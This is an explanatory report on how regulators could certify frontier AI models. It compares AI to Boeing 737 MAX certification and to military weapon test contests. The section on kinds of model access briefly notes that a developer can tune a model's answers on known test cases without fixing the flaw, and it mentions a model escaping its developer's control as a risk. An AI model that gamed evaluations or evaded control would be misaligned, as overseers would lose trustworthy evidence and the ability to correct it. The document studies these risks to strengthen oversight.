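# Regulator access to data and testing for certifying frontier AI systems

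## What certification is and what a regulator can ask for

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets stated requirements, and the maker needs it before selling the product or putting it to use. Airliners, new medicines and nuclear reactors all need some form of it. The company seeking the certificate, called the applicant, makes a safety claim and gives the authority evidence for it. For example, it may claim that an aircraft can lose an engine on take-off and still climb away. The applicant designed the product and ran most of the tests, so it nearly always knows more than the officials deciding on the certificate. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and cars have worked on that imbalance for decades. Lawmakers now face it with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used in training.

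Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the core of such a regime "approval regulation". The regulator requires a firm to test its product before a step such as release, then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company tests a new molecule on animals, then on people in three phases. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely. The company then submits a massive dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, which the agency uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can still order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

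A regulator's power to refuse certification affects firms long before it refuses anyone. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the agency usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would and follow the agency's methods more closely. Most of the regime's cost comes from this testing, and very little comes from the agency's decision.

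Under certification, the applicant bears the burden of proof, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. Many ordinary products are sold under the opposite rule, where a government that wants something withdrawn has to show that it is dangerous. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic follows that second rule. As the law firm Baker Botts explained in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The department would need to point to a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. If the department's evidence fell short, the release would go ahead.

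### Audits, inspections and voluntary tests

An audit is different from certification, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit ends in an opinion. The product can stay on sale throughout, and a bad opinion has only the consequences that customers, insurers or some separate law attach to it. The audits the paper proposes also cover a whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally, whereas a certificate normally attaches to one product. A certifier may well use an audit as evidence.

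An inspection is narrower. Officials visit a site or examine a product to see whether it conforms to the rules at that moment. The FDA, for example, decides whether a drug's design is acceptable when it approves the drug, and it inspects factories to check whether they are making what it approved.

When testing is voluntary, a developer can decline it and can therefore bargain over its terms. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials may learn a great deal in that time, but the order gives them no power to block a release if the results are poor.

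Compulsory testing is not certification unless the regulator can also veto release. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them. They argue that testing and veto power strengthen each other, because an agency can set detailed rules for tests largely because it needs the results to decide whether to grant approval.

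### Three rights

To judge an applicant's claim, a regulator can ask for engineering data, testing and the use of independent evaluators. Engineering data means the design records, calculations, code, test results and logs behind the claim, rather than a summary of them. Testing means the right to run tests itself or to order the applicant to run them. Independent evaluators are people or bodies outside the maker's control that test or assess its product.

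Suppose the maker of a pressure cooker claims that the safety valve always opens before the lid can burst, and the regulator is allowed to read the maker's files but not to test the cooker. The files contain drawings of the valve and a log of 200 successful trials. The drawings show the valve as designed, which may differ from the valve the factory makes, and the log contains only the trials the maker chose to record.

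Suppose the regulator may test cookers but may not read the maker's files. It buys twenty new cookers and heats them, and all twenty valves open. The maker's engineers know that the valve spring weakens after about 500 uses, and a memo in the files records this. Without the memo, the regulator has no reason to test an old cooker.

A regulator needs evaluators who are independent of the developer and have access to its internal records and AI systems. If the developer's employees do the reading and testing on the regulator's behalf, they are paid by the company seeking certification. Even if they are honest, they may give the system the benefit of the doubt. Independent evaluators without access to the records or systems are no better off, because they can assess only what the developer says publicly.

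Regulators let an applicant's own staff make findings, a practice called delegation, because the staff have the expertise and the regulator lacks the people. Boeing employees made many of the findings behind the 737 MAX's certificate. The journalist David Sanger (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that Boeing cannot certify its own planes, but this is true only of the final certificate. Independence is also a matter of degree, since an outside firm that the applicant selects, pays and can replace next year has reasons to please the applicant. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

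Another kind of test is the fly-off, in which competing products perform the same tasks under the same conditions. The method comes from procurement, especially of military aircraft, where a buyer who can afford only one design wants to know which is better. A certifier needs to know whether a single product is good enough, and a ranking alone doesn't show this, because both products may be safe or both unsafe. Comparison helps a certifier mainly when it already knows something about the safety of one of the products.

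### Engineering data for an aircraft and for a model

The engineering data for an aircraft include drawings, material specifications, load and stress calculations, the flight-control software, analyses of how each system could fail, results from wind-tunnel, rig and flight tests, and records of faults in service. An engineer can trace a claim about the wing through the drawings to a calculation and then to a test.

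A frontier model has no drawings. Its behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusted automatically, and nobody can yet read a safety property off those numbers as an engineer reads a thickness off a plan. The data behind a safety claim are correspondingly more scattered:

- The weights, which are the numbers themselves. Whoever holds them can run the model, study its inner workings and train it further.
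- The training data, meaning the text, images and code from which the model learned. They can show whether dangerous material went in, and also whether the questions of a safety test did, in which case a good score may be memory.
- Training logs, the running record of how the developer trained the model, with its settings, its computing power and any odd behavior along the way.
- Code, both for training the model and for the software that surrounds it in use.
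- Internal evaluation results, including the tests that went badly and those the developer dropped.
- Safeguard designs: the filters, monitoring and refusal training that the developer relies on to block harmful use.
- Incident records, covering cases in which the model did something dangerous or someone got past its safeguards.
- Versions trained not to refuse. Developers teach a public model to turn down dangerous requests, and a refusal tells an evaluator little about whether the model could have complied. A version without that training shows what a user could obtain if the safeguards failed.

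Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its computing power and makes safety decisions. They want so much non-public material because public information seldom shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

The difference between data and a summary matters most for incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and California already requires such reports within 15 days. These reports are the company's account of what happened, which it writes from its logs, and the logs are the engineering data.

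### Four kinds of access to a model

Evaluators' access to this varies a good deal, and the usual terms for describing it come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) extended those terms to cover documents and data as well.

With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. That is enough to run sets of test questions and to try to talk the model past its safeguards. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. A tester looking for weaknesses can use these to see when a change of wording has made a forbidden answer more likely, even if the model has not produced it yet.

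White-box access is full access to a model's weights and activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. It usually includes the ability to fine-tune the model, or train it further. An evaluator with this access can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output and search for failures systematically. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that the model has but does not normally display. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, logs, internal test results, documents and staff.

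The last of these four kinds of access is separate from the others rather than a higher level of access. In the comparison of methods by Casper and colleagues, white-box access does not let an evaluator examine the training data or source code, and outside-the-box access does not by itself let an evaluator query the model. A regulator with a model's complete weights could still be unaware of problems its developer had already found.

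Authors also define "white-box access" differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code, and usually leaves out only the training data. A statute that granted "white-box access" without defining it could lead to a dispute over whether it covered the source code.

The two papers differ in emphasis on black-box access, the weakest kind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, queries are easy to repeat, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but stress how much they miss. Evaluators have to guess which of the vast number of possible inputs matter, and they cannot test a model separately from the filters placed around it. A developer who knows the test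 can also adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This last weakness seems the most serious for certification, since an applicant has an obvious motive to exploit it.

Companies reasonably worry that deeper access could leak their weights. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights. This largely addresses the worry about theft, but evaluators then depend on the system that gives them access, which the developer may have built.

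### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither federal law nor the frontier-AI laws of California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut required a developer to get a certificate before releasing a frontier model. Sanger observed that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data center than to release the models that will run in it.

Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the order's provisions on frontier models cannot be read as authority for any mandatory license or preclearance. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 is voluntary and, as the National Law Review noted in *Trump's AI Accord*, sets up no government certification process. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*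 (2026). State laws go further by imposing duties, but none of the duties described here requires an official's approval before release. The California, New York and Illinois laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by the think tank AEI. The lawyer Jonathan Tam adds in *United States* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 and that Connecticut's narrower law deals with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

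In practice, developers have had less freedom than the statutes suggest. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Later that month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues from these events that the United States already licenses frontier models in effect. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of the administration, but OpenAI itself said publicly that the government had requested the limited preview.

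The government could therefore delay a release, but calling the result certification would stretch the word. A certificate is a finding that a system meets stated requirements, and nobody outside the process could see any requirements. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had still not published it in September.

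Rules differ outside the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires conformity assessments before certain high-risk uses of AI, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, but developers don't have to wait for its approval. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from public services that can influence public opinion. Because this is a government check on services, it would be too strong to say that no country requires any government check before release.

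Bills in Congress would bring the United States much closer to certification. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as in effect formalizing what the administration already does. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, though most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (AP, December 4, 2026) reported no clear consensus on which of the competing ideas could make it into a final law.

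## Aircraft type certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of an airliner by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. The FAA had a legal right to the information it needed about MCAS, yet some of its certification engineers did not learn in full how it worked until after the first crash.

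### From application to certificate

Under the federal aviation rules in the eCFR, a company begins by sending the FAA an application form, a three-view drawing of the aircraft and the basic data it has so far. An application for an airliner is normally valid for five years, and a company that takes longer may have to meet newer safety rules. Boeing applied for the first MAX in June 2012 and finished a few months before the five-year limit.

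The FAA and the company then settle the certification basis, the set of rules the design has to meet. For a new design, these are mostly the rules in force on the date of application. If the rules don't adequately cover a novel feature of the aircraft, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The MAX took a different route because it was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, the company has to show that the changed parts and any parts they affect comply, but nobody has to reassess the rest. The certification basis for the MAX therefore combined rules from 1967, 2012 and the years between. This account comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review team after the crashes with experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The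 team concluded that the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effect on the whole aircraft.

The two sides also agree on the means of compliance, which are the methods the company will use to prove that it meets each rule. These might be calculations, ground tests or flight tests. FAA advisory circulars describe methods the agency already accepts. If the company proposes an unusual method, the two sides can negotiate it in a document called an issue paper. They must close every issue paper before the FAA grants the certificate.

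Section 21.21 of the rules requires the applicant to submit "the type design, test reports, and computations necessary to show" that the product complies. Section 21.31 defines the type design as the drawings and specifications, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines the product's strength, and any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type. The applicant must also tell the FAA how it has shown compliance and sign a statement that it has complied. Federal statute, as published by OpenJurist, also requires an applicant submitting design data to certify that the data demonstrate compliance and that any standard the design does not meet is offset by something that provides equivalent safety.

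The company tests the aircraft before the FAA does. It must check that the materials, parts and assembly match the drawings, finish the necessary ground tests, and give the FAA a flight-test report signed by its own test pilot. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, nobody may alter the aircraft between the check against the drawings and the FAA's test. Without that rule, the FAA could test an aircraft that differed from the one in the documents.

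The FAA can then carry out its own tests. The eCFR's *§ 21.33 Inspection and tests* (version current in August 2026) requires each applicant to allow the agency to make "any inspection and any flight and ground test necessary to determine compliance". Under section 21.35, the FAA can also require the company to make whatever flight tests the agency finds necessary. For most airliners these include at least 150 hours of flying to show that the aircraft is reliable, or 300 hours if it has a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before.

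Once the evidence is complete, the FAA must decide whether the design meets the applicable rules, or makes up for any shortfall with equivalent safety, and whether any feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If both findings are favorable, the applicant has a right to the certificate. The second finding lets the FAA refuse an aircraft that meets every specific rule but is still dangerous, so the agency had the legal power to stop the original MAX design, provided someone recognized the danger.

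### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA relies on others for some of these findings. Section 44702(d) of the federal transportation code allows it to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private people. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), it can give that role to a unit inside a manufacturer. Boeing has such a unit, staffed by its own employees.

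In 2019 about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft program, some of them new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work. These staff had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself and audit those that Boeing's staff made.

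The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and handed over more as the project went on. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* described the outcome as "virtual self-certification". That is a little too strong, since the FAA made its own test flights and issued the certificate. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the arrangement unusual, and observed that the FAA did not seem to let other companies' units accept certification plans as a general practice.

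Regulators have good reasons to delegate besides their need for staff and expertise. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate in some form. The safety record was also excellent, with one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review. However, this record doesn't show how much delegation contributed, because airlines, pilots, air traffic control and better technology also helped. An official committee that reported to the US transportation secretary in January 2020 supported keeping delegation. Four months later, the FAA published a plan for acting on the committee's report, according to the agency's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

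The Joint Authorities team thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed closely involved, but found that the FAA had not done so with MCAS.

The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. FAA interviews with these engineers had already led to a formal finding about the pressure. Boeing's procedures also made it harder for them to raise concerns. They had to try to settle difficult questions inside the unit before going to the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly to understand a method of compliance that the agency had documented, but they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer who suspected that a Boeing manager was wrong would have had good reason to hesitate before raising the issue.

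### How MCAS worked and how it grew

Boeing began the MAX in 2011 under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, modifying the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits too low to the ground for the MAX's larger engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift.

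The problem first appeared in a test maneuver called a high-speed wind-up turn. As pilots pulled back on the control column, the resistance slackened, but FAA rules call for a smooth response. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not help enough, and then turned to software. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

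MCAS originally operated in fast, steep turns that airline pilots hardly ever make. During flight testing, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to cover those conditions and increased how far the function could move the stabilizer from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now activate in ordinary flight after take-off, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

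The safety case for MCAS assumed that pilots would react quickly. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to respond, and Boeing used those figures in its design. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would travel just over one degree, which Boeing expected a pilot could correct. A full movement of 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds.

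The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. The three-second part dated back decades, to when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study with working airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to events they expected. Unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it.

In a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing never gave this result to the FAA. The committee presents the ten seconds as the time the pilot needed, but the Boeing document it cites refers to a "slow reaction time scenario", so the delay may have been part of the test. Either way, the session showed that the safety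 of MCAS depended heavily on how quickly the pilot responded. If the FAA had known this, it would have had an obvious reason to run the same test with airline pilots.

Boeing's failure analysis contained another weak assumption. It classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", one level below catastrophic, which meant that the probability could be no higher than one in 10 million. Boeing got there by multiplying the probability that the system would fail by the probability, which it put at one in 1,000, that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant range of conditions at the time. With that second factor included, the system itself could fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass:

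1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The Joint Authorities team said this was not a standard way to show compliance. Boeing had taken the figure of one in 1,000 from FAA guidance that, in the team's view, was meant for choosing flight tests. A summary giving only the final probability would have hidden the assumption, so the FAA would have needed the calculation to challenge it.

### What the FAA saw

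Boeing did tell the FAA that MCAS existed. In a 2020 letter to the House committee, the company said its employees had repeatedly identified the function by name to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had called it new. The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is severe on Boeing. It accepts that the company did not hide MCAS from regulators but criticizes it for playing the function down. Notes from a 2013 meeting show that Boeing employees worried that stressing that MCAS was new could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing described MCAS as an extension of the 737's existing speed trim system, which was technically correct.

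The description of MCAS was scattered among the MAX's certification documents, many of which were revisions of papers for the previous 737. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The detailed hazard analysis, with its main assumptions, was in internal Boeing papers called coordination sheets. The FAA received only a summary, which arrived when the agency was about to authorize its own test flights, too late for it to influence the design.

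The FAA at first kept approval of the safety documents covering MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), MCAS did not get a detailed review partly because Boeing indicated early in development that it would rarely activate. That was a reasonable description of the early version. The FAA needed to revisit the decision once Boeing had extended the function, but the documents that should have prompted this still described the weaker system.

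The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the certification. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020) reported that Boeing had submitted no certification documents detailing the change, and that FAA flight-test staff knew of it but key certification engineers did not. The test staff had flown the aircraft, but the engineers were responsible for asking what would happen if a sensor failed.

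The FAA board that decided on pilot training was also not fully aware of how MCAS worked, so it could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn about it. In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, saying that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", and the FAA agreed. When the MAX entered service, the pilots of the two aircraft that crashed had manuals that did not describe MCAS.

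After Lion Air flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, the FAA reviewed the original certification. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that, according to the inspector general, the agency's certification engineers did not examine MCAS in detail until then. The Columbian dates that work to January 2019. Boeing aimed to finish new software by April 12, 2019, but Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10.

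The FAA's legal right to data failed here largely because the agency had to know what to ask for. Section 21.33 would have allowed it to time a pilot's response in a simulator when MCAS received a false sensor reading. Nobody at the FAA ran this test, because the people with the authority to order it had come to believe, from what Boeing told them, that MCAS was a minor function. A second inspector general's report, from 2021, criticized the agency for relying on manufacturers to say which changes were significant, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*.

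The Joint Authorities team thought that better information would probably have changed the outcome. MCAS used the stabilizer to alter the feel of the control column, a use the regulations did not address. The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, and the work on it would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The team had the benefit of hindsight, since it already knew which system to look for when it spent two weeks intensively reviewing compliance documents at Boeing. An FAA engineer in 2016 would have faced the same scattered documents without knowing that one of the many changes in them was deadly.

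More engineers would have helped the FAA, but not enough if they still received outdated summaries. The agency also needed a single, complete description of MCAS that Boeing would have to revise whenever the design changed, and someone outside Boeing with the time and authority to question it.

### The redesign and the second regulator

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020. The safety issues that the FAA (2022) lists in the original design include MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of authority it had over the stabilizer. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

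This time the FAA kept approval of the redesign for itself. It also appointed a board of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the new MCAS independently (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

Boeing could still influence the evidence even though the government kept control of the approval. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee, then under Republican control, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA responded that some of the allegations were unsubstantiated. If the committee was right, Boeing affected the measurement that had been most in doubt since 2012, while the whole industry was watching. The FAA's authority over the tests does little good if the applicant can coach the participants.

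The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out a separate review. Before the crashes it had relied heavily on the FAA's findings, as regulators with mutual recognition agreements usually do. In 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself and examine the rest of the flight controls as well as MCAS. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in Canada in September 2020, and it cleared the MAX on January 27, 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

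EASA reached the same overall decision but set slightly different conditions. It allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, because the constant shaking of the control column could distract them. It also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches and got Boeing to agree to develop a third source of angle-of-attack information, calculated by software from other instruments. In December 2022 Congress required the MAX fleet to have that system and a way of shutting off false warnings, with the deadline counted from the certification of the larger MAX 10.

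A second review of this kind is expensive, and much of the work repeats what the first regulator did. EASA's review was still worth having, because it produced safety measures the FAA had not required. EASA could review the aircraft independently because it had its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing could not sell the aircraft in Europe without EASA's approval. A foreign regulator that accepts the FAA's conclusions gives much less protection, because it will usually repeat the FAA's mistakes.

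### The 2020 reform act and delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires airliner makers to give the FAA safety-critical information even if the FAA has delegated the related findings. The information must cover the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. Makers must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any poor handling they have used software to correct. They must update the FAA as the design changes.

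MCAS would have fallen under these rules from the start. The duty on automatic systems is probably the most useful, because it applies even if the maker considers the system minor. The duty to report hazardous failures is easier to avoid, since it depends on what the maker considers hazardous. In 2016, Boeing could have argued that an MCAS failure was not hazardous because its pilots would react in four seconds.

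The act also limits delegation. For a feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA may not delegate a compliance finding or the review of a safety assessment until it has checked the underlying assumptions about human behavior. Routine tasks are exempt. The FAA must approve new members of a manufacturer's unit, and supervisors may not interfere with their work for the agency.

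Congress still lets company employees make the findings, and the conflict of interest remains. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit and reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate against the unit's members, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

In June 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to act on its behalf for three years. The agency has been more cautious about airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, in the second case because of production faults. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing them in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the other weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built.

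## Fly-offs and independent operational testing of weapons

A fly-off lets a military buyer choose between two competing aircraft, whereas the FAA judges whatever aircraft a company submits. The US Department of Defense adopted fly-offs in the early 1970s, after a series of expensive failures. Its contracts had covered both development and production, which committed it to buying weapons before anyone had tested them. An official panel told it to stop signing such contracts and to make companies compete with prototypes instead.

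### The YF-16 and the YF-17

One of the first contests was between two light fighters, the General Dynamics YF-16 and the Northrop YF-17. *Combat Relevant Task*, an official Air Force history, describes the contest (Scrogham, 2014). The Air Force checked the data in each bidder's proposal by testing a scale model supplied by the bidder in a wind tunnel. It then paid the two winners to build two prototypes each. The flights began as a demonstration of technology, but in April 1974 the defense secretary turned them into a competition to supply the Air Force's next fighter.

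Both aircraft had to perform the same sequence, called the Combat Relevant Tasks. Each carried full internal fuel, two missiles and 500 rounds of ammunition. At 30,000 feet it had to make four sustained turns at Mach 0.9 and three at Mach 1.2, then accelerate from Mach 0.9 to 1.6. After using up the missiles and half the ammunition, it had to climb, cruise for 500 nautical miles and still have enough fuel to circle for 20 minutes at sea level. Because the tasks were combined, a fighter that burned too much fuel in the turns could not complete the rest, and a company could not quote its best turn from one flight and its best range from another.

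The Air Force planned the program flight by flight with both companies, and its engineers agreed with them on common methods of measurement and analysis. Company pilots, Air Force test pilots and combat pilots were each to fly a third of the 300 hours. The Air Force's own test center processed the data. According to the test director, Lieutenant Colonel James Rider, frequent aerial refueling let both prototypes fly the tasks on the same day in the same air mass, so the weather favored neither.

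The pilots were a weaker part of the test. Only Rider and one combat pilot, Lieutenant Colonel Maurice Johnston, flew both aircraft about equally. Most of the others kept to one, so they had little basis for comparing the two. General Dynamics also objected to an Air Force pilot who was outspoken about the YF-16's control stick, and a general replaced him. The company may have been right that he was unfair, but the episode shows that a maker could influence the choice of evaluators even in a test the government ran.

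The YF-16 generally did better than General Dynamics had predicted, while the YF-17 fell short of some of Northrop's predictions. A buyer who had compared only the predictions would have underestimated the YF-16's advantage. Only the YF-16 could complete all the Combat Relevant Tasks. The flights also exposed a fault that would not have appeared in any design document. The YF-16's engine stuck at idle five or six times, and investigators traced the problem to metal shavings left in the fuel control during manufacture.

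When the Air Force chose the YF-16 in January 1975, it had learned which prototype was better at one kind of mission, but not whether either was ready for service. Neither prototype had a full weapon system, and Rider said that the thorough flight testing came later, with the F-16.

### The Sergeant York

In 1980 the Army held a similar contest, called a "shoot-off", for an anti-aircraft gun it later named the Sergeant York. The gun, which had twin radar-directed barrels, was meant to protect forces near the front from helicopters and attack aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics developed rival prototypes over 29 months, with very little government supervision. *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, reconstructs what went wrong.

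Both prototypes arrived so unfinished that the Army canceled a 30-day demonstration meant to come before the shoot-off. Both then showed numerous shortcomings. Safety rules limited how realistic the firing could be, and the Army had few guns to test. The Army put off several questions until after the production decision, including whether ordinary soldiers could operate and maintain the gun and whether it would survive as part of a larger force in combat.

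The Army picked Ford's gun and signed a contract in May 1981 with three options to buy guns at fixed prices. The options fell due on set dates, whether or not the gun had met its technical goals. GAO did not dispute that Ford's prototype was the better one, but it said both were too immature for the Army to choose yet. The Army had good reason to think Ford's gun was better than its competitor, but it moved toward production without knowing whether the gun worked well enough.

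Later tests of the gun gave several warnings. A check that ended in January 1982 failed to show that Ford had corrected all the faults, but officials supported production anyway. The Army's test agencies then tried to measure the gun's reliability and durability, but gave up because the prototype was unfit for testing. A GAO official told the Senate that the Army's project manager and the contractor jointly ran a smaller test instead (Connor, 1984).

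Congress heard little of this. Connor described a durability test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. In its data sheet, the Army told Congress only that there had been fewer events than planned, which was true but did not reveal that the gun had completed less than a tenth of the distance.

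The targets were also too easy. In June 1985, the Army fired the gun at remote-controlled jets and helicopters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985), the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, John Krings, said they could not maneuver or hover. Ford said the gun had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters. Denny Smith, a congressman who opposed the weapon, watched an Army videotape and counted far more than 18 passes by the targets, often with two guns firing. If he was right, fewer than half of the passes ended in a kill. Ford's figure could be accurate but misleading, because it left out how many chances the gun had to hit each aircraft.

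The gun also did well when tested against its contract, meeting 141 of 163 specifications, or about 87%. But the system that powered and moved the gun ran for an average of 36 hours between breakdowns instead of the required 260. The contract's warranty covered only the specifications, so Ford could have satisfied it with a gun that failed in battle.

The first attempt at a realistic test came between April and June 1985. The Army simulated battles with the Sergeant York defending its forces and compared the losses with those under the older Vulcan gun. To pass, the new gun had to reduce losses to air attack by 27 to 36 percent. There were 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each, and officials reached opposite conclusions from them:

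- The Army center that first analyzed the test thought 51 trials too few and gave more weight to the 1,200 or so occasions on which the gun could have engaged an aircraft. It found the gun ineffective.
- The Army's operational test agency excluded trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat. It found that the gun met the standard.
- The Army secretary's office, which set the Army's official position, found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan.
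- Krings's office, reviewing the same data for the defense secretary, found only a marginal improvement and judged the gun ineffective and unsuitable for combat.

The Defense Department told GAO that the Army's final assessment drew on better data than the first one. Excluding the harmless aircraft may also have been sensible. GAO did not report how the gun would have scored with those trials included, so the effect of leaving them out is unclear. But the Army badly wanted this gun, and an evaluator who can discard trials during the analysis has considerable control over the verdict.

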